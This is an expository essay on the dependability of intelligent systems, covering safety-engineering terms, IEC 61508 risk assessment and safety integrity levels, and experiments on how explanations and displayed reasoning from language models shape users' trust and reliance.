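# The dependability of intelligent systems and the limits on assessing their risk

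## What dependability, hazard and risk mean, and how conventional software is assessed

The dependability of intelligent systems is a problem in safety engineering. People who build aircraft controls, railway signals or medical devices must show that there are good grounds for trusting a product before anyone relies on it. For conventional software, they have established methods, which international standards set out in detail. These methods are poorly suited to systems that learn or reason. Safety engineers were already debating the reasons in 2000, and the makers of robots, self-driving cars, diagnostic software and general-purpose AI have since met the same difficulties.

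### Dependability, and the chain from fault to failure

The usual vocabulary dates from 2004. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defined dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Service means the system's behaviour as experienced by its users, who can be people or other machines. "Justifiably" means that there must be grounds for the trust. A control program that nobody has examined may run for thirty years without trouble, but nobody has grounds to trust it on the day it is installed.

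Every real system sometimes fails, and this definition gives no way to tell how many failures are too many. Avižienis and colleagues therefore add a second definition, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Someone has to decide what is acceptable and should record that decision in the specification.

Dependability is an umbrella term for availability (the system is ready to work when needed), reliability (it keeps working correctly without interruption), safety (it does no catastrophic harm to its users or surroundings), integrity (nothing alters it improperly) and maintainability (people can repair and change it). No system has any of these properties completely, so engineers treat them as matters of degree and probability. The properties can also conflict. For example, a signalling system that stops every train whenever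 there is the slightest doubt about safety is safer but less available.

A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect causes, and a failure is the resulting departure from correct service. For example, a drug pump's programmer might store the dose in a variable too small for large numbers. This fault can lie dormant for years while nurses enter ordinary doses. When a nurse enters a large dose, the stored number wraps round to a small one (the error), and the pump delivers too little of the drug (the failure). A check that compared the entered dose with the stored one could catch the error before the pump failed. Without such a check, the failed pump becomes a fault in a larger system, the patient's treatment.

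Sources differ on the order of error and fault. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a software standard in which the error comes first and the fault is its manifestation in the program. The order in the drug pump example is more common in work on dependability.

### Hazard, risk, and why reliable does not mean safe

A hazard is a condition of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), illustrates the difference with a washing machine. The hazards are the rotating drum and the water. They become dangerous when someone opens the door while the machine is running, and the consequences range from a wet floor to crushed or severed fingers. A good door lock greatly reduces the risk without changing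 the drum.

A system can be safe or reliable without being both. When a train halts because its equipment has developed a fault, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, count the halt as a safe failure. A fleet that halted every morning would be safe but very unreliable. A machine that ran for years between failures would have excellent reliability figures even if every failure killed someone.

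Rüdiger, Wagner and Badreddin, in *Behavior Based Description of Dependability*, define reliability and safety mathematically for mobile robots. Let B be the set of all behaviours that the designers allow, and let S be a larger region that contains B and that the robot cannot leave without catastrophe. The robot is reliable as long as its state stays in B, and safe as long as its state stays in S. A robot that leaves B but stays in S has failed without endangering anyone.

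The weakness of this definition is its condition that S contains B. This assumes that a robot doing what its designers intended can never cause a catastrophe, which real specifications don't guarantee. Khlaaf insists that safety engineers must look for the harm a system can do while it meets its specification, as well as the harm it does when it falls short. Her example is an automated car that is required to get into the correct lane before a turn. The car could do that by cutting across traffic, so the engineers need a separate safety requirement, for instance that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

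Complex systems can also fail when every component meets its own requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of the worst recent failures to unanticipated interactions between components, sometimes triggered by a component fault. Their examples include the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. When a system meets its specification but still does something unacceptable, Avižienis and colleagues classify the problem as a fault in the specification. They concede that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

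### A conventional assessment, step by step

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998, and industries from chemicals to cars have their own related standards. A basic guide to the standard by the IEC (2004) gives the simple example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged solid cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade.

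The analysts first define what the machine does and where its boundary lies. The motor turns the blade, and the operator opens the cover, which may happen many times a day or less than once a month. The analysis should include people and surroundings, because a boundary drawn around only the motor and blade would leave out the operator's hand.

Then they search for hazards, usually in a workshop with people who design, operate and maintain such equipment. One common technique, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), pairs each property of a process with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "late", and the group asks what each combination would lead to. For this machine, pairing "braking" with "late" reveals that someone's hand could touch a moving blade. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that hazard analysis is not an exact science and that even its best methods depend on skill and experience.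 People have plenty of experience with covered blades. The resulting safety function in the IEC guide is that when the cover rises by 5 millimetres or more, the circuit cuts power to the motor and applies the brake, so that the blade stops within one second.

Lundteigen rates the severity and likelihood of harm on separate five-point scales. An amputated hand would score 4 for severity, the grade for severe injuries or a single death. With daily cleaning and no interlock, the likelihood might well score 5, meaning once or several times a year. Assessors look up the pair of scores in a grid called a risk matrix, which classes some risks as unacceptable and others as broadly acceptable. For risks in between, the owner must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The risk from the unguarded blade is unacceptable. Lundteigen acknowledges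 that drawing these lines is uncomfortable, since any line implies that some deaths or injuries are acceptable as long as they are rare.

The next step is to express "acceptable" as a number. The IEC guide gives only the final grade for this machine, so the figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. If the owner will tolerate one amputation in 2,000 years of machine operation, and one dangerous interlock failure in ten injures somebody before anyone notices it, then the interlock may fail dangerously once in 200 years. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the target is 1/(200 × 8,760), or about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

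That number determines the safety integrity level, or SIL. This is a grade from 1 to 4 that fixes how much risk reduction a safety function must give and how rigorously engineers must develop it. It attaches to a function, such as stopping the blade, and not to the whole machine. Lundteigen reproduces the bands from the standard:

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed at least once a year or continuously | Probability of failure on each demand, for functions needed less than once a year |
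| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Operators lift the cover far more than once a year, so the middle column applies and the target falls in the band for SIL 2. That is also the grade in the IEC guide.

Often several safeguards reduce the same risk. Lundteigen describes a tank in which a valve closes unexpectedly about once a year and the pressure builds up. If the owner will accept an overpressure once in 1,000 years, the safeguards together must reduce the frequency a thousandfold. An electronic shutdown function that fails once in 100 demands and a mechanical relief valve that fails once in 10 together achieve this (100 × 10 = 1,000). The multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently, which they don't if a single fault can disable both.

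Finally, the engineers check that the finished product meets its target. For the blade, they add up the dangerous failure rates of everything the safety function needs. If the switch contributes 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the circuit and its contactors 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the motor and brake 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the target. If a programmable controller does the switching, they also work down from the software requirements through the architecture and modules to the code, then back up through tests at each level, comparing every stage with the one that fed into it.

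This comparison, which checks whether the product matches its specification, is called verification. Validation checks whether the specification itself is right, for example whether 5 millimetres and one second really protect a hand. Bloomfield and Rushby note that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate. Validation cannot, because it depends on assumptions about the world outside the machine, and they say those assumptions are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the process.

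### Random and systematic failures

Adding up failure rates makes sense for switches and brakes because many of their failures are random. Contacts wear out, springs weaken, and radiation disrupts chips. Nobody can predict when a particular switch will fail, but observing ten thousand of them is enough to measure the failure rate.

A systematic failure comes from a fault that people introduced in the specification, the design or (for a trained system) the training. It recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. The switch can fail this way too, if someone chose the wrong type. Software can fail only this way, because code does not wear out. Every copy of a program contains the same faults. With the same inputs, internal state and timing, a program will fail on its first day exactly as it would after ten years. The computer running it may break at random, but that is a hardware failure.

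Software failures can still look random from outside. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time, so the result depends on tiny differences in timing. Avižienis and colleagues call such faults elusive and say they make up most of the faults remaining in large, complex software. The randomness comes from which conditions the program encounters. A program therefore has a probability of failure for a given pattern of use, and that probability changes with the pattern.

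A second identical switch protects well against wear because two switches seldom wear out at the same moment, but a second copy of a program, given the same inputs, will usually make the same mistake as the first. Avižienis and colleagues say that protecting against reproducible design faults requires versions that are designed and implemented separately.

The software has no wear-out rate that engineers could add to the 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. IEC 61508 deals with this through the other half of the SIL, the rigour of development. In Lundteigen's extracts from the standard, computer-aided checking of error-prone parts of a programming language carries no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 and is "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4. The required effectiveness of project management is low at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. The aim is to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible compared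 with the numerical target.

A SIL 2 certificate combines a calculated failure rate for the hardware with a grade for the care taken in developing the software. No calculation in the assessment shows that this much care produces software good enough for that rate, so this remains an assumption. Lundteigen acknowledges that the numerical measures do not cover all types of failure.

### Intelligent systems and the debate of 2000

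Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many professionals doubted that any software should be used in safety equipment. They preferred hardwired relays, whose behaviour they could understand and check. Software faults could stay hidden for long periods, and a careless update could introduce new ones. Industry bodies spent the 1990s working out how to use the technology safely, which led to IEC 61508.

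An intelligent system, as the term is used here, learns its behaviour from data or works it out by inference, whereas the designers of conventional software write the behaviour down case by case. An expert system for medical diagnosis works by inference, using a reasoning program to combine rules that people have written. An inspector can read each rule, but with a thousand rules nobody has written down what the system will conclude about every patient. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that even where the reasoning is provably valid, its soundness depends on the choice of premises. A neural network that detects pedestrians learns from data. Its developers supply examples and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, so no one writes a rule for recognising a pedestrian.

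According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, still current in July 2026, does not permit the use of artificial intelligence. ISO and IEC published a technical report in 2024 with some approaches to using it, and work is under way to turn the report into a formal standard.

Doubts about whether intelligent systems can be assured go back at least to 2000. Around the end of September that year, Ken Frith wrote to the Safety Critical Systems Mailing List, which the University of York maintained, that the thought of applying formal proofs to intelligent systems left him cold. He asked how anyone could give satisfactory assurance for something that changes itself as it continues to learn. Over the next few days several prominent specialists in software safety joined in, including Nancy Leveson, Bev Littlewood, Peter Ladkin and Martyn Thomas. They discussed the shortcomings of existing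 methods, an American experiment with automated highways, and whether engineers should back out of such projects.

Chris Harper, then a doctoral student at the University of the West of England, replied with the paper *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*. Harper repeats the list members' advice that anyone who had to put AI into a safety-critical product at the time should redesign the system without it. If the customer refused, they should isolate the AI behind conventional interlocks, and if that was impossible, withdraw from the project. Harper wrote the rest of the paper for people thinking about systems ten years or more away.

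Harper had two complaints. The first concerned structured and formal methods, which use disciplined notations, and in the formal case mathematical proofs, to turn a specification into a program without mistakes. These methods help developers describe a system correctly but give little help in deciding how it should behave, and Harper held that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. The second was that the safety requirements for certifying aircraft and similar systems, and the analyses engineers carry out to meet them, rest on traditional assumptions, such as that a human pilot handles the interaction between the machine and its environment. Under this second complaint, he considered what affects the "perceived dependability" of intelligent systems and what constrains anyone who tries to assess their risks.

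## How dependable a system seems and how dependable it is

Perceived dependability is how dependable a user, assessor, regulator or member of the public judges a system to be, rightly or wrongly. Harper uses the phrase once, in the outline of his paper, without defining it. He probably meant the judgement of professional assessors, because the topics he discusses under it mostly concern the certification of aircraft. But the phrase is more useful if it covers everyone who deals with a system, since they all form some opinion of it.

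The drug pump that stored large doses wrongly would have seemed dependable to nurses who entered only ordinary doses. People also make the opposite mistake and reject machines that do a job better than they can. Some intelligent systems are easier to misjudge because they produce fluent reasons for believing each result.

### Perception, trust, reliance and acceptance

Dependability is a property of a system, while perceived dependability is a belief about it. Sommerville, Dewsbury and colleagues (2004), in *Dependability and Trust in Organisational and Domestic Computer Systems*, treat dependability as trustworthiness. They say that a trustworthy system can win users' trust, but that users' earlier experience and the system's origin influence whether they trust it. They also define trustworthiness as a degree of user confidence, which partly confuses the two, since a badly built system can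 inspire confidence too.

Trust also differs from reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) follows human-factors research in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. A nurse may distrust a pump but rely on it because the ward has no other. Acceptance is the decision to allow a system into use, made by someone with the authority to do so (here, the hospital). Sommerville and colleagues point out that operators inside an organisation usually can't discard a system they dislike, but people at home can.

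Trust and reliance do not always change together in experiments. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that sets out the claims in a language model's answers about research papers, with the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model with this interface than with an ordinary one (p = 0.015), but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with warm and personalised chatbots, trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust that significantly predicted reliance. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to what people will do. Researchers add to the confusion by writing "trust" when they have measured agreement with an answer.

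### What users, assessors and the public have to go on

Users see only their own small share of the system's results, and they may never hear of an error that has no immediate consequence. Professional assessors can read the specification, design documents and test reports, but they often have to decide before the system has been in service, so their evidence is mostly about how it was built.

Most members of the public have neither kind of evidence. Sommerville and colleagues list what they rely on instead: experience with comparable systems, the provider's reputation, the price, how much they stand to lose, and whether a regulator or compensation scheme backs the service. In 2004 many people were still reluctant to bank over the internet, although the technical safeguards were, if anything, stronger than in traditional banking. Those who did bank online preferred banks whose names they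 already knew. A bank with a reputation to lose has a reason to build its software carefully, so its name is some indirect evidence that the software is dependable.

### Calibration

Strigini (1996) gives the usual definition of calibration in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*. A person is well calibrated if x per cent of the predictions they make with x per cent confidence come true.

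Suppose an AI assistant is right 90% of the time, but its users believe it is right 97% of the time. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, but the users expect only 30 to be. Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and always reveals any error, while an undetected error wastes 20 minutes. Checking every answer would take 1,000 minutes, and checking none wastes 2,000. The users expect to lose only 600 minutes (30 × 20) if they don't check, so they sensibly decide not to, and they lose 1,000 minutes more than if they had checked everything.

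In general, checking is worthwhile when the probability of an error is greater than the burden of a check divided by the harm from an error. If the true error rate is 10%, users should check whenever an error would be more than 10 times as bad as having to check. Users who believe the rate is 3% won't check unless an error would be more than 33 times as bad.

Users are slow to correct this kind of mistake through experience. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, a user who checks ten answers has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding no error, and a user who checks fewer learns less. Better systems make the problem worse in one respect, because their errors are rarer. If the assistant were right 99% of the time, ten checks would find no error about nine times out of ten, and a user would have little chance of distinguishing 99% from 99.9%.

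Besides good calibration, users need discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Strigini notes that a weather forecaster could be perfectly calibrated by announcing the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Likewise, users who gave each of the assistant's answers a 90% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated without knowing which 100 to check.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both. For calibration they sorted answers into bands by stated confidence and computed

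ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in band m, N is the total, and the last two terms are the average confidence and the share of right answers in that band. ECE stands for expected calibration error. Users who give every answer 97% when 90% are right have an ECE of 0.07. For discrimination the researchers used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

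In one experiment, 122 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, together with the explanations these models give by default, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to the answer internally, which users normally don't see. The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

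The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Current models do much better on such questions, which should shrink the overestimate. Higher accuracy would not by itself help anyone identify the remaining wrong answers.

### After people see a machine make a mistake

Older research found that people trusted machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real past students had done. One group practised on 15 students and saw how far off their predictions were. Another saw how a statistical model had done on 15 students, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then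 chose whether their own next ten predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it. Confidence in the model averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale among people who had seen only its predictions, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions. People's confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.47 if they had seen only their own mistakes and 2.70 if they had seen nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the model forecast better than people did in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task, and almost twice as large on a second task about airline passengers.

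Across the five studies, 741 people saw how the model performed and how they or another person performed, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even those 610 were less willing to bet on the model than people who had never seen it work, although this difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

This result concerns how people respond after seeing errors, though it is often cited as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. Participants who had seen no predictions were more confident in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70). This makes the result easier to reconcile with *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), which reports a preregistered experiment. People in that experiment evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written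 them, and did not systematically favour the human answers.

Researchers disagree about which errors reduce trust. Freel et al. (2025) describe some studies in which trust fell by a similar amount after any noticeable error, however severe, and others in which the effect depended on how easily people could detect the error and how they interpreted it. On either view, an error reduces trust only if people notice that something went wrong.

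Several remedies for algorithm aversion make people more willing to use an algorithm without improving it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found a small average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had the largest effect, 0.55. One of the approaches they consider most promising is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, which would work just as well for a bad algorithm.

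### Explanations, confidence and displayed reasoning

A wrong forecast becomes visible when the true figure arrives. A wrong answer from a language model may never become visible, and it usually comes with an explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from an invented model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it had an explanation, and whether it had links to sources. The percentages show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

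| Theta's answer came with | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made the wrong answers sound more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a safety engineer would want.

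Sources might not work this well elsewhere. Those in the experiment were real and relevant, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some people treated the presence of links alone as a sign of quality. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites earlier work in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that naming sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions.

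Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People do use such clues, but they still accepted the answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when the wrong explanation was consistent.

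A longer explanation can by itself make people more confident in an answer. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 people answers with a long explanation, a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase).

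The phrases strongly affected people's confidence, which was lower when an answer began with an expression of doubt. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability. In these cases people were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, though their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Such phrases help only if developers tie them to something that tracks accuracy. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel reports on research in which four language models, like the human participants, tended to overestimate how well they would do on tasks such as trivia questions.

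Many chatbots also display a version of the reasoning that preceded the answer, which may not be the real basis for it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested the effect of displaying reasoning on 752 people acting as hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. For the last 20, they also had a rating for personality fit, the most important factor in whether someone was a good hire. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating.

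Participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI on 77.3% of these last candidates. Brief reasoning raised this to 81.3% and long reasoning to 81.7%. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2% in the group without reasoning, compared with 16.2% in the group shown brief reasoning and 15.0% in the group shown long reasoning. These effects are small, but they appeared even though participants had good reason to discount the AI's advice and the reasoning could not have contained the fact the AI lacked.

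Length made no difference here, unlike in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. That may be because even the brief version contained a complete argument, or because agreement with a recommendation is a cruder measure than a stated probability.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides weaker evidence that displayed reasoning misleads people. The researchers gave 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged four right and four wrong AI answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

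| Participants saw the answer and | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| The full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

According to the abstract, reasoning traces made people accept more answers, whether or not the answers were correct. In these figures, however, the full reasoning increased acceptance only of correct answers. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. This is promising, but each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, and chance alone could easily produce a seven-point gap between two groups of that size.

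Participants rated the one-sided argument as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the full reasoning, which the answering model had produced on the way to its answer, as the least helpful.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers who spotted an error planted in a model's reasoning reported much less trust in the model, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as they trusted one with clean reasoning. Trust depended most on whether the reader agreed with the conclusion. That limits how much displayed reasoning can help a user who doesn't already have a good idea of the answer.

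### How experts misjudge dependability

Professional assessors know more than users and have more time, but they face a harder question. A user wants to know whether one answer is right, while an assessor may have to decide whether a system will fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, based on design documents, test results and the developers' habits. No single piece of this evidence proves the conclusion, so the assessor has to use judgement to combine it.

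According to Strigini, expert judgement is trustworthy when experts have learned to recognise patterns by seeing many similar problems, finding out the correct answer to each, and having information relevant to the answer. An electrical engineer can meet these conditions when predicting how a circuit will behave. Nobody meets them when judging whether a system will fail only once in a billion hours, because that would require having observed several similar products that convincingly achieved this rate. Strigini finds it more reasonable to believe an expert who says that a system will not be as reliable as required, since that expert has probably seen projects fall short.

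A clean record is only weak evidence that an expert's risk estimates are right. Suppose an expert has approved 20 products and said that each had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident. If the true chance for each was 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher, there would still be a 98% probability that none of them had caused one.

Where researchers have been able to check experts' predictions, some have been poor. Strigini describes an experiment in which engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before it collapsed. Their predictions formed two clusters, and the true height lay between them, outside both groups' 95% confidence limits. In another study, software engineers believed they found more faults by testing programs than by reading them, but the records showed the opposite. Strigini also mentions a preposterous safety estimate for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy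 machine whose unsound design killed several patients.

Psychologists have proposed mechanisms for such mistakes, and Strigini applies them to safety work. People judge an event to be likely if they can easily imagine it, so an assessor will overestimate the likelihood of the kind of accident that was in the news and underestimate that of one that involves five unlikely steps. People also adjust their first estimate too little when new evidence arrives.

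A test can also look complete because it covers the scenarios that are easy to imagine. Strigini gives the example of testing a controller by switching on each input in turn while leaving the others off. With 20 inputs, this covers only 20 of more than a million possible combinations.

Some of the pressure to believe that a system is safe is emotional. An expert who knows that a subsystem could kill people may cope by dividing its hazards into those that the design already prevents and those too improbable to matter. Strigini warns that someone reasoning this way would classify any system as practically free of hazards. Developers also overrate what they control, and often wrongly believe that a program is correct once they have fixed the latest bug.

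He cautions that most of the experiments used ordinary people, often psychology students, and that his choice of sources favours a pessimistic view. One critic, Gerd Gigerenzer, argued that many of the supposed fallacies disappear when the question uses counts of events. Suppose 10 programs in 1,000 contain a dangerous fault, and a review flags 9 of them but also 99 of the 990 sound ones. It is then fairly easy to see that a flagged program is probably sound, since only 9 of the 108 flagged programs are dangerous. Many people would conclude that a flagged program is almost certainly dangerous if they were told instead that the review catches 90% of dangerous programs and has a 10% false-alarm rate.

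Strigini accepts that counts help and recommends using them. He also recommends breaking a large judgement into smaller ones and having experts list the possible events before estimating any probabilities. When experts disagree, he recommends going through all the evidence again rather than taking a majority vote. These precautions should improve a judgement, but he admits that they don't show how good it is.

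The review dates from 1996, when it was doubtful whether assessors with long experience of electromechanical equipment could judge equipment that contained software. Learned systems raise the same doubt about software assessors. These assessors learned to recognize a well-built program from programs that people wrote line by line, and there is little reason to expect that skill to carry over to neural networks.

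AI tools may not help assessors either. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues studied experts who were checking the results of published research. AI assistance gave the experts no measurable advantage and was associated with finding fewer major errors.

Harper worries that assessors may ask for too much. A mathematical proof that a program matches its specification rightly gives certifiers more confidence, but he thinks it has set a false standard for everything else. A theory about how a machine will behave in the real world can be tested but not proved, and a later test may refute it. Flight-control software still uses Newton's mechanics, which relativity has superseded, and airliners are still allowed to fly with it. Assessors who insist on proof could reject a good intelligent system, though Harper doesn't say how much testing they should accept instead.

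### Which properties change perception and which change the system

Some properties affect how dependable a system seems but not how often it fails. Examples include longer explanations, a familiar brand, and a message that many other people found the system useful.

Other changes affect how dependable a system is without users noticing. Correcting the drug pump's variable would prevent a serious failure, but nurses who entered ordinary doses would not notice. Passengers also don't know whether their aircraft's flight-control system uses the design Sommerville and colleagues describe, in which separate teams write different versions of the same component and the system disconnects a version that disagrees with the rest. This design makes the software significantly more reliable, though by less than theory predicts, because the teams share the same training and unclear specifications.

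A third group of factors affects both how dependable a system seems and how dependable it is. Frequent visible failures, for example, make a system less dependable and lead people to expect more failures. Even then, perceived dependability can change while actual dependability stays the same. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people lost confidence in a statistical model after watching it make mistakes, although the model was no worse than before.

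Whether a feature makes a system more dependable or only makes it seem so sometimes depends on what counts as the system. Links to sources don't make a language model more accurate. But when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised the share of participants who answered correctly from 22% to 32%, and when it was right they raised it from 67% to 73%. Links therefore make the system more dependable if it includes the user, but change only how dependable it seems if it is the model alone. *Dependability and Responsibility in Context* argues that the traditional idea of dependability needs extending for systems that include people as well as computers.

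### Whether perception is a matter for safety engineers

A safety engineer might object that people's beliefs about a system's dependability are not an engineering concern, since a bridge doesn't get weaker when people doubt it. On this view, the engineer's job is to make the system dependable and gather evidence that it is, while what people believe about it is a matter for marketing or user training.

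The trouble is that a system's failures cause harm partly according to what people do about them. If checking always catches an error, the share of answers that are wrong and get through is

error rate × (1 − share of answers checked)

Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and its users check 60% of its answers. Then 4% of all answers are wrong and unchecked. A new version is wrong only 5% of the time, but its explanations are longer and more polished, and users check only 10% of its answers. The share that is wrong and unchecked rises to 4.5%, although every test of the assistant alone would show an improvement. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that checking usually falls this steeply, but in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a display of reasoning was enough to make people use their own knowledge less well.

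People also decide what to use a system for based on how dependable they believe it is. Someone who will accept any tool that errs less than 5% of the time on a task will use an assistant that errs 10% of the time if they think it errs only 3% of the time. Underrating a system has drawbacks too. A driver who switches off an automatic emergency brake after one false alarm loses its protection, even if the brake has a good record.

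When regulators certify a system, they have to rely on what assessors conclude about its dependability, so an assessor's overconfidence can let a dangerous system into service. Users may then reasonably treat the certificate as evidence that the system is dependable and check it less, so the assessor's mistake also removes a safeguard that might have caught the failures.

The objection is right that users' good opinion of a system is no evidence that the system deserves it. High scores in a survey of users' trust should not be used to support a claim that the system is safe. If trust has risen and accuracy hasn't, they may indicate a hazard. Engineers should therefore treat a change in the wording or length of an AI's explanations as a change to the product's safety, and observe how users act on the new explanations before release, even if the AI's answers are the same.

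## Behaviour that is learned or inferred instead of specified

An assessor has to find out what a system will do, whatever people believe about it. For the machine with the covered blade, assessors could check the product against a written requirement that it stop within one second, then ask whether that requirement protected a hand. Nobody has written such a requirement for a neural network that detects pedestrians, because nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

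### Harper's two sciences

Harper divides engineering knowledge into "design science" and "natural science". Design science covers how to express a system in some notation and turn that description into a working product without adding mistakes. Natural science explains and predicts what happens in the world. For the blade, checking that the controller's code matches the one-second requirement belongs to design science, while finding out how fast a hand can reach under the cover belongs to natural science.

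He starts from the premise that a formal proof shows that an implementation matches its specification, which states what the system should do. The proof takes the specification as one of its axioms, so engineers can't use the same proof to show that the specification is right.

Harper says that intelligence is a property of how a system behaves in its environment, and that any claim about such behaviour is a theory about the world. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that tests can refute such a theory but never prove it, whereas a proof about the code stays valid as long as that version of the code exists. So a proof about the code cannot establish that a system behaves intelligently or safely.

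Harper illustrates the usual priorities with a paper by Nancy Leveson and colleagues on specifying TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. By his count, which he admits is a crude measure, about five pages deal with how collision avoidance should behave and about 20 with the specification language.

All of this applies to conventional software too. A proof that a drug pump's code matches its specification doesn't help if the specification gives the wrong maximum dose. But engineers have good theories about pumps and blades. Harper says most safety-critical systems rely on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine in a desired state by measuring and correcting it. He knew of no equally mature theory for intelligent systems.

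Engineers can infer more from each test when they have a good theory. If a car's braking distances at 50 and 100 km/h agree with the laws of mechanics, they can be fairly confident about its braking distance at 73 km/h. Without a theory of how a detector works, its success on one photograph is much weaker evidence that it will succeed on the next.

Popper's account of testing fits this problem imperfectly. A single missed pedestrian refutes the claim that a detector never misses one, but not the more realistic claim that it misses fewer than one in a million. Harper deliberately sets statistics aside and asks when a theory has survived enough attempts to refute it. That question is hard to answer without statistics when everyone expects the system to fail occasionally.

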